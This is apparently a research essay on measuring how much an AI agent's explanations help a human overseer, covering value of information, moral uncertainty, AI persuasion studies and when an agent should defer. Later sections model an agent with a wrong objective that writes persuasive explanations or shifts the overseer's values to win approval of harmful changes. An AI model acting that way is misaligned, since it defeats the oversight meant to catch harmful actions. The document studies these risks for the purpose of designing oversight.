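A complete factual explanation therefore recovers 100% of the factual value and 2.5/3.0, or 83%, of the joint value. The missing 0.5 comes from the quarter of cases in which re-identification is possible and the overseer's concern is weak. In those cases the overseer refuses the release as a precaution and loses the 2 it would have been worth.

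The separate gains add up to 4.0, which is more than the joint gain, because learning either the facts or their own values is enough for the overseer to avoid the release worth −12. Once the overseer knows the facts, learning their values adds only 0.5, and once they know their values, learning the facts adds 1.5.

This overlap affects whether the agent should explain or ask about values first. An overseer with a weak concern would approve whatever the facts are, so they need no explanation. Suppose that reading the explanation takes time worth 0.5 units and settling the overseer's values takes time worth 0.1. If the agent asks about values first and explains only to an overseer with a strong concern, the average time is worth 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35 units. If it explains first and asks only when re-identification is possible, the average is 0.55. Both orders lead to the same decisions, so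 asking first is better here. If values take longer to settle than the explanation takes to read, which seems at least as likely, the agent should explain first.

### When neither is worth anything alone

Learning about the facts and learning about one's own values can also each be useless without the other. Suppose an agent proposes a change that will make a search tool either faster or more thorough. The overseer doesn't know which it will do, or whether they care more about speed or thoroughness. Approving is worth 1 if the change improves what they care about more and −1 otherwise, refusing is worth 0, and all the probabilities are 50%.

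Without information, approving is worth 0 on average. If the overseer learns only that the change makes the tool faster, approving is still worth 0, because they are equally likely to want speed or thoroughness. Learning only that they care about speed doesn't help either. If they learn both, they approve in the half of cases where the change suits them, for an expected payoff of 0.5.

A complete factual explanation then has a joint share of zero. Its share of the factual value is 0/0, because the facts alone are worth nothing. Only the joint value of the three is positive, so an agent that considered explaining and asking separately would do neither, and the overseer would lose the 0.5.

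### Moral information

The uncertainty in these examples could be about preferences or morality. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) applies the value of information to morality. It defines moral information as anything that should change how likely a person thinks some fundamental moral claim is, including arguments, experiences and intuitions. The book measures options by their choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing them. The value of moral information is the expected choiceworthiness of the decision made with it minus that of the decision made without it.

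In their main example, the head of a foundation has $10 million to give. Spending it on malaria nets would provide 100,000 years of healthy human life, while spending it on a campaign against caged hens would improve the lives of 380 million hens. She is 99% sure that improving the hens' lives has no value, but thinks there is a 1% chance that the improvement for each hen is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. The campaign's expected value is then 38,000 healthy years, so she should choose the nets. But if she learned that the hens count, she would switch and gain 3.7 million years. Perfect moral information is therefore worth 1% of that, or 37,000 years, and she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million for it.

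No one can obtain certainty about ethics, so MacAskill and colleagues also calculate the value of studying the philosophical literature. This is worth about 23,000 years if she thinks the majority of philosophers get such questions right 90% of the time, and about 3,000 if she thinks they are right 75% of the time. At 70% it is worth nothing, because she would choose the nets whatever she read. By the same formula, the value reaches zero at a reliability of about 73%.

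The probabilities are invented, and MacAskill and colleagues call the example highly idealised. They suggest estimating the reliability of ethical study from how often it has changed one's view and how much that affected one's decisions. A changed view may also be a sign of overconfidence or overreaction, as they acknowledge, so this method could overstate the value of study.

An overseer in the dataset example could use the same reasoning to decide whether to spend an hour thinking about privacy. If they already have a complete factual explanation, the hour is worth at most 0.5 units for this decision. It could be worth much more if a hundred similar proposals are coming, because they could reuse the conclusion each time.

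### Comparing payoffs across value systems

The foundation's calculation assumes that a healthy human year has the same value on both moral views. The dataset example makes a similar assumption by giving the release of a safe dataset a payoff of 6 under both weak and strong concern. Without an assumption like these, we can't average the payoffs across the views, and the joint share has no definite value.

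Multiplying every payoff by the same factor doesn't affect the share, but multiplying only one value system's payoffs does. In the table, the payoffs for weak concern stay at 6 and 2, while those for strong concern are all multiplied by the same factor.

| Strong-concern payoffs for approving (safe, re-identifiable) | Value of the facts | Value of both | Joint share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, −24 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 90% |
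| 6, −12 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 83% |
| 2, −4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 1.33, −2.67 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 25% |

An overseer who knew that their concern was strong would make the same decisions in every row, since their threshold is always 33%. But doubling the payoffs in the second row raises the joint share from 83% to 90%, and dividing them by 4.5 lowers it to 25%. The share changes because the amount the overseer could have gained changes, while the residual loss stays at 0.5 in each row because a fully informed overseer loses only the releases worth 2 on the weak view.

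With a weak concern for privacy, re-identification lowers the value of a release by 4 units, from 6 to 2. With a strong concern, it lowers the value by 18, which is 4.5 times as much. This could mean that the strong view gives privacy 4.5 times the weight and the benefits of release the same weight, as in the original example. It could also mean that both views give privacy the same weight and the strong view gives the benefits 4.5 times less weight, which is the reading used in the last row.

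MacAskill and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in arguments about eating meat. Suppose someone is unsure whether animal welfare matters 10,000 times less than human welfare or just as much. The second view could mean that animals matter far more than the person thought, or that humans matter far less. MacAskill and colleagues work out payoffs for choosing between chicken and a vegetarian meal under both readings. If the second view means that animals matter more, the person should avoid the chicken when they think that view is more than about 1% likely. If it means that humans matter less, the threshold is about 99%. MacAskill and colleagues treat the two readings as different moral theories, and a person may give some probability to each.

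In *Loudness*, Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014) show that an agent's choices depend only on the product of a value system's probability and its scale, which they call its loudness. If we rescale each value system's payoffs to run from 0 to 1, the dataset's strong concern has a loudness of 75% and the weak one 25%, because the original payoffs have ranges of 18 and 6. Doubling the strong payoffs raises the strong concern's loudness to 86%. An overseer who is 50% sure of the strong concern on the doubled scale therefore acts exactly like one who is 67% sure of it on the original scale, so we can't tell the two apart from their decisions.

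Researchers disagree about whether anything determines the scale for comparing utility functions. MacAskill and colleagues argue that many moral theories share a scale of choiceworthiness that is independent of any one theory. Fallenstein and Stiennon see no standard grounds for such a comparison when the uncertainty is about another agent's preferences, because those preferences determine utilities only up to a scale. The result of averaging over utility functions depends on how each function is represented, so Boutilier (2003) examines when averaging gives sensible decisions.

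A company can often fix the scale by convention. If an hour of engineers' time is worth the same under both value systems, the company can express every payoff in hours. This is reasonable if the overseer is unsure only about privacy. It is harder to defend if the overseer is also unsure how much the company's work matters, because an hour then has a different value in each system.

### Objections to treating values like facts

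The Analogical View, as Makins (2025) calls it in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, treats moral uncertainty like factual uncertainty. It appeals because one theory covers both moral and factual uncertainty and takes account of the stakes. People wear seatbelts although they don't expect to crash, and for the same reason an overseer might refuse a release that is probably acceptable but could be seriously wrong. Makins discusses three objections to the view, including the lack of a common scale.

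Another objection is that some moral views don't provide numbers. The Ten Commandments, for example, don't specify how much worse one violation is than another. Suppose an overseer gives some probability to the view that "never release data without the customer's consent" is an absolute rule. To enter that view in the payoff table, the overseer has to invent a number, and the joint share will depend on that number.

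The third is that a very unlikely view can dominate the decision if the stakes are high enough on that view. Suppose the overseer is 99% sure that their concern is weak but gives a 1% probability to the view that releasing a re-identifiable dataset loses 10,000 units. The average payoff for releasing it is then about −98, so they refuse, even though releasing it is worth 2 on the view they think is almost certainly right. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, considers rescaling every view's values to have the same statistical spread. He rejects this remedy because it removes the sensitivity to stakes that made the approach attractive. Stretching each view's payoffs to run from 0 to 1, as in the third row of the table above, has a similar drawback, because a view on which privacy breaches are catastrophic gets no more weight than one on which they are a nuisance.

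Other theories avoid comparing scales, but they change what an explanation is worth. Under one, the overseer acts on the view they think most likely. If they are 51% sure that their concern is weak, they approve every release, so a factual explanation is worth nothing. If they are 51% sure that it is strong, they refuse without an explanation and approve safe releases with one, so the explanation is worth 3. A small change in probability can therefore make a worthless explanation valuable. Under another theory, which Makins attributes to Harman and Weatherson, people ought to do whatever the true moral theory requires, however uncertain they are. An evaluator who agreed would use only the payoffs of the true value system, but would first have to know which one it is.

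Makins wants to keep the Analogical View but take the numbers from the person instead of the theory. In the example, the overseer would ask themselves how much they would want the release if a strong concern for privacy were right. The answers all express one person's desires, so they share a scale, and an absolute rule can get a number too. This approach seems a better fit for an overseer than for moral philosophy in general, because a company asks for a particular person's judgement. But people may not have stable answers to such questions, and errors in their answers would carry over into the share.

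### What it is worth to ask

Computer scientists have worked on a practical version of the problem, in which a program has to advise someone without knowing their preferences. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, start with a probability distribution over utility functions, which they estimate from earlier users. The program then repeats four steps:

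1. Find the decision that is best on average over the utility functions still possible.
2. Estimate how much the user would lose by accepting it, compared with the best decision for their true utilities. If the loss is small enough, stop.
3. Otherwise, ask the question with the highest value of information.
4. Update the probabilities with the answer.

The value of a question is its EVSI, calculated with answers about the user's values instead of evidence about facts. The questions are standard gambles, which ask whether the user would prefer a guaranteed outcome to a lottery that gives the best outcome with a stated probability and the worst outcome otherwise.

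Chajewska and colleagues tested the program on decisions about prenatal tests, which can detect Down's syndrome but carry a risk of miscarriage, using the utility functions of 51 pregnant women from an earlier study. The model has 108 possible outcomes, but with a loose stopping rule the program needed only 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the woman's age. The average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, although one woman lost 0.28. A stricter rule took 5.9 to 9.0 questions and reduced the average loss to at most 0.015 and the worst loss to 0.087.

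Three good questions can therefore be enough when only a few preferences matter for the decision. But the test measured the program against preferences the women stated in an interview, and Chajewska and colleagues point out that different interview methods give very different results for the same person.

Errors like these can remove the value of asking. In the dataset example, suppose the overseer says whether their concern is weak or strong, and the answer is right 80% of the time. Without a factual explanation, the answer is worth 0.8, about half the value of knowing for certain. After a complete explanation, it is worth nothing. If the overseer knows that re-identification is possible and says that their concern is weak, approving has an expected value of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 12 = −0.8, so they should refuse anyway. The answer would have to be right more than 86% of the time to help.

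Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, shows that choosing one question at a time can fail even when the answers are reliable. In one of his examples, a user likes two neighbouring outcomes out of six, but the program doesn't know which two. It can also choose a safe outcome worth about 0.75. One question can at best reduce the six possible pairs to two, and the best gamble is then worth about 0.73, so the program would still choose the safe outcome. No single question therefore has any value, and Chajewska and colleagues' method would stop without asking any. A second question can identify the pair and raise the value to about 0.95.

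Boutilier's program plans whole sequences of questions, each with a penalty for the user's effort. It treats the dialogue as a partially observable Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions in which the true state is hidden. Here, that state is the user's utility function. The results were preliminary, and the program sometimes repeated questions or asked nonsensical ones. An agent that must both explain facts and ask about values faces the same planning problem, as the search-tool example shows.

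These methods average over utility functions, so they need a common scale. Boutilier notes that averaging requires assumptions about how the functions compare and suggests that worried readers think of utility as money. Wang and Boutilier instead choose questions by minimax regret, which makes the largest possible loss as small as possible. This requires no probabilities for the value systems, but it still needs a common scale. In the dataset example, it compares a regret of 2 for refusing with a regret of 12 for approving.

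### Overseers who differ from each other

Health economists use a closely related calculation when patients differ in what they want. Basu and Meltzer (2007), in *Value of Information on Preference Heterogeneity and Individualized Care*, define the expected value of individualised care as the gain from choosing each patient's treatment by that patient's preferences instead of giving everyone the treatment that is best on average. For 65-year-old Americans with prostate cancer, they estimate this gain at about $70 million a year, compared with $0.7 million for finding the treatment that is best on average.

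The formula is the same as the one for the value of learning one's values. If half of a company's overseers care weakly about privacy and half care strongly, replacing a single company policy with letting each overseer decide by their own values gains 1.5 per proposal. The estimate in money depends on who pays, though. When insured patients don't bear the difference in cost between treatments, the value of individualised care almost disappears, because they choose treatments that are not worth their cost. Likewise, an overseer who doesn't bear the consequences of a release might learn their own preferences perfectly and still not make better decisions for the company.

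The calculation also helps rule out questions. *The Role of the Expected Value of Individualized Care in Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*, a study of glaucoma treatment, finds the figure most informative when it is close to zero. If the value is near zero, a company can use one payoff table for everyone and focus on explaining the facts.

*The Value of Preference Information in Agency Relationships* (Vetschera, 1998) studies a manager who pays an employee a fraction of the profit without knowing how much the employee cares about money. The value of preference information is how much higher the manager's average profit would be if they learned about the employee's preferences before choosing the fraction, compared with using the best single fraction without that information. Like EVPI, it can't be negative, and making the information more detailed never lowers it.

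Vetschera also tested whether entropy, a measure of how much information an answer carries, predicts this value. In the simulations, the average correlation between the two ranged from about 0 to 0.77 depending on the setting, and in some decision problems it was strongly negative, because a rare answer can be the only one that changes what the manager does. Vetschera still concludes that entropy is a good general guide, but the statistical models that include it explain only about a quarter of the variation. For an agent choosing what to ask an overseer, it seems safer to calculate how the answers would affect the decision.

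### Three ways to report the share

When the overseer's values are uncertain, an evaluator can report the share of the factual value, the share of the joint value, or a separate share for each candidate value system. To compare these options, suppose a real overseer in the dataset example approves 60% of safe datasets and 60% of re-identifiable ones without an explanation. With an explanation, the overseer approves 90% of safe datasets and 20% of re-identifiable ones.

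| Reporting rule | V0 | VE | VF | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 0.3 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 0.70 |
| Joint | 0.3 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 0.59 |
| Weak concern | 2.4 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 0.31 |
| Strong concern | −1.8 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.69 |

The facts-only share is the fairest measure of an explanation that only tries to convey facts, because it doesn't penalise the agent for doubts that facts could not resolve. But it can hide the most important problem, as in the search-tool example, where the facts alone have no value and the share is undefined. It can exceed 1 if the explanation also helps the overseer settle their values. An explanation that raised this overseer's payoff to 3.3 would score 3.0/2.7, or 1.11.

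The joint share counts everything the overseer could gain, so it shows whether to spend effort on their values as well. But it needs a probability for each value system and a common scale. Doubling the strong-concern payoffs while leaving the decisions unchanged raises the share from 0.59 to 0.63, and dividing those payoffs by 4.5 lowers it to 0.46.

A separate share for each value system uses only that system's payoffs, and rescaling all of those payoffs together doesn't change it. The overseer therefore doesn't need to weight the systems or put their payoffs on a common scale. Separate shares also show how the explanation's benefit depends on the overseer's values. The explanation makes the overseer refuse most re-identifiable datasets, which is a large gain if their concern about re-identification is strong and a small loss if it is weak. If the concern is weak, the explanation is worthwhile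 only because it also leads the overseer to approve more safe datasets.

The joint share is the average of the separate shares, weighted by each value system's probability multiplied by its gap, VF − V0. As long as every gap is positive, the joint share lies between the lowest and highest separate shares, here 0.31 and 0.69, whatever the probabilities and the scale. The dispute about comparisons therefore hardly matters for the evaluation when the separate shares are close together, but when they are far apart, the joint share mostly reflects the evaluator's choice of scale.

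The share is undefined when the gap is zero. Without an explanation, the ideal overseer approves every release, which is already the best they can do on the weak view. A complete factual explanation leads them to refuse re-identifiable datasets and lowers their payoff on that view from 4 to 3, but the share can't show this loss. An evaluator should therefore report the change in payoff next to each share. With many candidate value systems, showing only the lowest and highest shares may be enough.

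We would report the facts-only share with the separate shares, and add the joint share only where people agree on a scale. Separate shares are most justified when the uncertainty is a disagreement between people. Fallenstein and Stiennon point out that someone who is unsure of their preferences can learn more about them, whereas a group with conflicting interests can't find out who is right. If two managers must approve the dataset together and one cares strongly about privacy while the other doesn't, there are no values to discover, so the joint value of 3.0 includes 0.5 that no explanation or question could recover.

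All three rules also assume that the overseer's values are there to be found, and that the explanation doesn't alter them.

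## When the explanation changes the overseer's values

Suppose the overseer in the dataset example starts with a strong concern for privacy. Without an explanation they refuse the release, because approving it would be worth −3 on average. The agent argues that people worry too much about privacy, but doesn't tell the overseer whether outsiders could re-identify the customers. The overseer's concern goes from strong to weak, and they approve the release.

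By the overseer's earlier values, which include the strong concern, the conversation lowered the value of the decision from 0 to −3. Full information would have brought 3, so the share is −3/3 = −1. By their later values, which include only the weak concern, the same conversation led to an approval worth 4. That is also the most that full information could bring, so the share is 4/4 = 1.

The formula can't settle the matter because it assumes that V0, VE and VF all come from one payoff function. Taking each value from the concern the overseer held at the time makes things worse. V0 = 0 and VF = 3 would then come from the strong concern and VE = 4 from the weak one, giving a share of 1.33. Adding 3 units to every payoff under the weak concern, including the payoff for refusing, would change no decision. But it would raise the share to 2.33, because the constant would be added only to VE and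 so wouldn't cancel.

The table compares the agent's argument with a complete factual explanation, for an overseer who starts with a strong concern and refuses everything.

| What the agent provides | What the overseer approves | Share by the strong concern | Share by the weak concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts | safe datasets | 1 | 0.75 |
| The argument | all datasets | −1 | 1 |
| The facts and the argument | all datasets | −1 | 1 |

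If an agent is scored by the values the overseer ends up with, it gets a perfect score in every row, since the facts alone leave the concern strong. The argument is the easier way to get that score because the agent doesn't have to find out whether the data are safe. In the last row, the overseer knows the facts but no longer needs them.

A change of values can also be an improvement. Suppose another overseer starts with a weak concern and approves every dataset. The agent explains which datasets are safe and describes what an earlier leak did to the people in it. The overseer becomes strongly concerned and approves only the safe ones. Measured by the strong concern, the payoff rises from −3 to 3, a share of 1, but measured by the weak concern, it falls from 4 to 3 and the share is undefined. Many people would say that this overseer learned something, but we can't distinguish this case from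 the first one by the payoffs alone.

### Whose values should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* studies this problem for AI systems in general. In their model, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let a person's reward function depend on their state of mind, which the AI's actions can change. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would if he came to believe them. No policy is best under both of his possible reward functions. The paper compares eight standards for such cases. Each either rewards influence people may not want or is so cautious that the AI often has to do nothing. Four kinds of standard matter most for explanations.

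Judging the explanation by the overseer's earlier values is the natural place to start, because a company that asks for a person's judgement wants that person's judgement, not one the agent supplied. The agent also gains nothing just by changing those values. But this standard preserves mistakes. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when someone records his preferences, an AI that serves those preferences will keep him believing. The standard also allows some harmful influence. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his ambition pushes him into it and leaves him unhappy.

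The earlier values may also be less definite than the payoff table suggests. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) argues that people often construct their preferences while answering questions about them. Its evidence includes preference reversals, in which two equivalent ways of asking rank the same options differently. Lichtenstein and Slovic's later book of the same title gives the example of choosing between options and pricing them. Simon et al. (2008) cite a comparison of preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, meaning that people build them rather than uncover them. In *Recognizing difficult trade-offs*, a survey of about 800 patients, the median rating was 10 out of 10 both for living as long as possible and for being comfortable and suffering little. These ratings provide little information about what the patients would give up. An overseer's "strong concern"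 may likewise come partly from the wording of a form. Even so, a neutral form is a better influence on that concern than an agent that seeks approval.

One argument for using the overseer's values after the explanation is that the overseer has by then heard the arguments and will have to live with the result. Another is that some values depend on experience. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes a person's core preferences, as becoming a parent can. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, ask whether people who foresee such a change should decide only by the preferences they have beforehand. But the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* explains that, on Paul's account, testimony can't tell people what they will be like afterwards. An agent's explanation is testimony, so the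 argument from experience gives little reason to use values that changed because of a few paragraphs of text.

The main objection to scoring by the overseer's later values is that the agent can choose the standard it is judged by. If we score each step by the values Bob holds at that moment, showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 the first time and +100 each time after that, so converting him gives a positive total over three or more steps. If we score every step by his final values, the total is positive from the first step.

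Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes a compromise in which a person judges options by a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. With equal weights on the two concerns, the agent's argument has a share of 0.17 and the factual explanation a share of 1. This ranking is sensible, but pure persuasion still gets some credit. Its share grows with the weight on the later concern and is positive whenever that weight is above 3/7. The average also requires a common scale for the two concerns, which raises its own difficulties.

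Values on reflection would avoid both the mistakes people start with and those that someone talks them into. They are also closest to what we want when we ask for a considered judgement. But nobody can observe them, and someone has to decide what counts as good reflection. More thinking may not be enough. *Clarifying values* (Fagerlin, Pignone and colleagues, 2013) cites research outside health care in which weighing pros and cons led people to focus on features that are easy to put into words, which may not be the ones that matter most to them. If people construct their preferences as they go, two equally careful rounds of reflection could also produce different values.

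The last standard requires every reward function the person might come to have to rate the AI's policy at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues call such a policy unambiguously desirable. In the dataset example, the factual explanation passes because it gains 3 units by either concern, and the argument fails because it loses 3 by the strong one. The standard uses only the sign of each gain, so the concerns don't need a common scale. But it can be too strict. It rejects the explanation that described the leak, because that explanation loses 1 unit by the weak concern, and in Bob's case it allows only inaction. It also covers every state of mind the AI could produce, so a policy can fail because of values the person would hold only after being manipulated.

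For approvals, we would calculate the share under both the overseer's earlier values and their later ones, and report the lower result. If the two results have opposite signs and the action is hard to undo, the overseer should decide by their earlier values. An overseer who refuses to release a dataset can approve it next month if they really have changed their mind, but nobody can take back a published dataset. The case for this default is weaker when delay would do serious harm or when the earlier values were mostly a first reaction.

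### How far AI systems shift people's judgements

Recent experiments show that a short conversation can change people's views on policy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. AI systems moved ratings by about 14 points more than a chat about a neutral topic, compared with 8.3 points for elite competitive debaters who had researched the issues and could win cash prizes. Among people who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

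The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants barely noticed inaccuracy, since the proportion of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with the sense that the partner had lied. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews similar results from 2025, in which AI agents persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. A long explanation may therefore win approval because it contains many claims, whether or not they are true.

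Opinions about policies mix values with beliefs about facts, so these results don't prove that anyone's values changed. Two smaller experiments come closer to showing that. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, then a week later discussed them with a language model that argued either from moral rules or from consequences. Each model strengthened the inclination it argued for and left the other unchanged. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their inclination toward rules and 0.98 in their inclination toward consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

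Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 young adults rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency if a rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. Where it argued for leniency, average ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and were 6.81 two weeks later. Where it argued for strictness, they rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one that talked about other things. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle, so drift could explain part of the change. Ratings in the neutral condition started near 5.5, so they had less room to drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but the sample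 is small, and only 26 people contributed to the result for strictness.

### Telling discovery from persuasion

Several tests could help an evaluator judge whether an overseer discovered a value or the agent moved them to it.

One test is whether the change survives an equally good explanation for the other side. This works best with groups. Suppose we randomly assign overseers to read the case for a release or the case against it, and 60% of the first group and 10% of the second end up with a weak concern. Random groups have, on average, the same values to discover, so for at least half of these people the outcome depended on which text they read. Lyu and colleagues' results roughly fit this pattern, but each model strengthened one inclination without weakening the other, so participants may have come to appreciate good reasons on one side without hearing those on the other. An overseer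 who read both cases might then settle on a stable view. The test also depends on the quality of the opposing case, so the agent seeking approval shouldn't write it.

Asking people again after a delay is easier to arrange. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of their participants for new ratings, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Most of the change was temporary, but this does not prove manipulation, because people can forget the facts that justified a change. Lasting changes are also ambiguous. Lyu and colleagues take persistence over two weeks as a sign that people had internalised the arguments, but people can internalise whatever they have been talked into. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, the shifts towards strictness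 and towards leniency both lasted. An overseer who has to decide today cannot wait for new ratings, so a delay is more useful for auditing a kind of explanation than for checking a single approval.

The evaluator can also tell overseers what caused the change, for example that the agent chose its arguments to get approval. If an overseer then returns to their earlier view, the argument probably worked only because they didn't know its purpose. Keeping the new view is weaker evidence that the argument persuaded them on its merits, because disclosure often has little effect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive, and Teng and colleagues cite a study in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after a warning. Some overseers may also reject a sound argument because they dislike its source.

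We would give the most weight to the test with opposing explanations, because it gives a result before the decision and measures the agent's influence directly. Passing all the tests still wouldn't prove that the new value is the overseer's own.

### What medical decision aids measure

Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that explain medical options and help patients work out what matters to them. Researchers judge them partly by values congruence, which is how well patients' choices match their stated values. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants. People who used an aid were 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values (95% interval 1.44 to 2.13). They also scored about 12 points out of 100 higher on knowledge, but regretted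 their decisions about as often.

Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health* reports only moderate confidence in its result on congruence, the match between patients' choices and their values, because only 21 of the 209 trials contributed to it. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) reviews exercises that ask patients to rate or trade off what matters to them, and finds that they reduced choices that went against stated values by 4 percentage points (interval 2 to 6). Congruence counts each choice as a match or a mismatch, so, like accuracy, it doesn't measure how much value a mismatch loses.

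It also tends to use the values patients hold after they have been informed. Fagerlin and colleagues found that 85% of 61 such exercises came after the information about the options. If the information had led patients to adopt a new value, a choice that followed from it would count as congruent. They also describe a study of patients with early prostate cancer who had already discussed the options with two specialists. Within hours of using a decision aid, almost all of them changed which features of the treatments affected their decision.

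The exercises can also shift values. Witteman and colleagues list a trial of 615 people in which making a series of choices between bowel cancer screening tests changed which feature people called most important, but not whether they intended to be tested. In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024), an exercise improved congruence without making patients feel clearer about their values.

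An evaluator of an agent's explanations can avoid part of this problem by asking two groups of overseers, one with the explanation and one without, for their values before and after the decision. Suppose all of them start with a strong concern, and 10% of the group without the explanation report a weak one the second time, compared with 35% of the group with it. The 10% reflects repeated questioning and ordinary changes of mind, and the other 25 points are the effect of the explanation. The evaluator should calculate both shares from everyone in each group, because the overseers who changed their minds are not a random sample.

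## Using the share to decide when an AI agent should defer

An agent that asks before acting loses part of the value of its knowledge, because the overseer will sometimes refuse a good change. But the overseer can also stop an agent that is pursuing the wrong objective. To decide when an agent should ask, a company needs to know how much value it would lose by letting the overseer decide instead of the agent, and how much damage the overseer would prevent.

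### The break-even chance of a wrong objective

In the running example, an agent with the right objective that acts on its own records gains 6 units per proposal. Suppose its objective is wrong with probability p, for instance because its training rewarded finishing changes quickly, and that 48% of the changes it would then make are harmful. With the wrong objective, acting alone would yield 0.52 × 10 − 0.48 × 40 = −14. The average over both cases is 6(1 − p) − 14p, or 6 − 20p.

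Assume for now that the overseer does equally well whichever objective the agent has. If the overseer's decisions are worth V, deferring is better when

p > (6 − V) / 20

Asking an unaided overseer is worth V = 0.6, so the agent should defer only when the chance p of a wrong objective exceeds 27%. With the explanation, V rises to 5.0 and the threshold falls to 5%. At p = 10%, for example, acting alone is worth 4, so the agent should act alone if the overseer is unaided and defer if the overseer has the explanation. The same is true for any p between 5% and 27%.

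The company only needs to judge whether p is above or below 5%. It should make that judgement itself, because an agent with a wrong objective may be certain that its objective is right.

### Why the share is not enough

The numerator, 6 − V, is the residual loss when full information means everything the agent knows. With that target, the explanation's share is 0.81, and

break-even with the explanation = (1 − share) × break-even without it

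which gives 0.19 × 27%, or 5%. The share shows how far the explanation lowers the bar for deferring, but not where the bar was. The table changes the damage from a wrong objective and then the overseer.

| Case | Acting alone with a wrong objective | V0 | VE | Share | Residual loss | Break-even, unaided | Break-even, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | −14 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 0.81 | 1.0 | 27% | 5% |
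| Less damage | −1 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 0.81 | 1.0 | 77% | 14% |
| Expert overseer | −14 | 5.5 | 5.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.5% | 1.3% |

An agent with a 10% chance of a wrong objective should defer in the first row and act in the second, even though the two rows have the same share. The case for deferring is strongest with the expert's explanation, which has the lowest share, because the expert loses so little.

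The break-even chance also depends on the target used to measure the residual loss. Against the true state, the loss is 2.0 and the break-even chance would be about 10%, which is too high because the agent can't secure 7 by acting alone. If the overseer knows something that the records don't show and earns 6.5, the agent should defer even when its objective is certainly right.

### When the agent also explains badly

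The 5% rests on the assumption that the explanation is honest and the overseer's payoff stays at 5.0 when the objective is wrong. But an agent that wants harmful changes will propose more of them, and may write its explanations to win approval. Let VW be the overseer's payoff in that case. Deferring is then better when

p > (6 − VE) / [(6 − VE) + (VW + 14)]

The second part of the denominator is the damage the overseer prevents. In every row below, VE is 5.0 and 48% of the changes the agent proposes under a wrong objective are harmful.

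| Explanations under a wrong objective | Approves harmless | Approves harmful | VW | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% | 5% | 3.2 | 5.5% |
| Persuasive | 90% | 60% | −6.8 | 12% |
| Overseer believes everything | 100% | 100% | −14 | never |

Proposing more harmful changes barely changes the break-even chance if the explanations stay honest. Persuasive explanations more than double it, because the overseer prevents less than half of the damage. In the last row, the overseer prevents none of the damage, so deferring only loses the 1.0.

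An experiment with an honest agent measures VE but provides no evidence about VW. To estimate VW, the company needs another group of overseers to read explanations from a model that is trying to get harmful changes approved.

### Deferring to a human who knows more

The off-switch game gives the same comparison as a formula. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the robot's incentive to wait for the human as

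Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is the action's value to the human and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of that value. The first term is the expected payoff of the human's decisions, so a measured VE can go straight into it. The second is the better of acting and switching off. With p = 10%, Δ is 5.0 − 4 = 1. With p = 0 it is 5.0 − 6 = −1, which agrees with their result that a robot certain of what the human wants should wait only for a human who never errs.

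The human in this game knows what the action is worth, U, and makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. The probability that the human allows an action is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. Real overseers can fail on the cases that matter most, as most of Anthropic's testers did. An estimate of VE from actual decisions includes such failures, whereas the formula treats them as unlikely.

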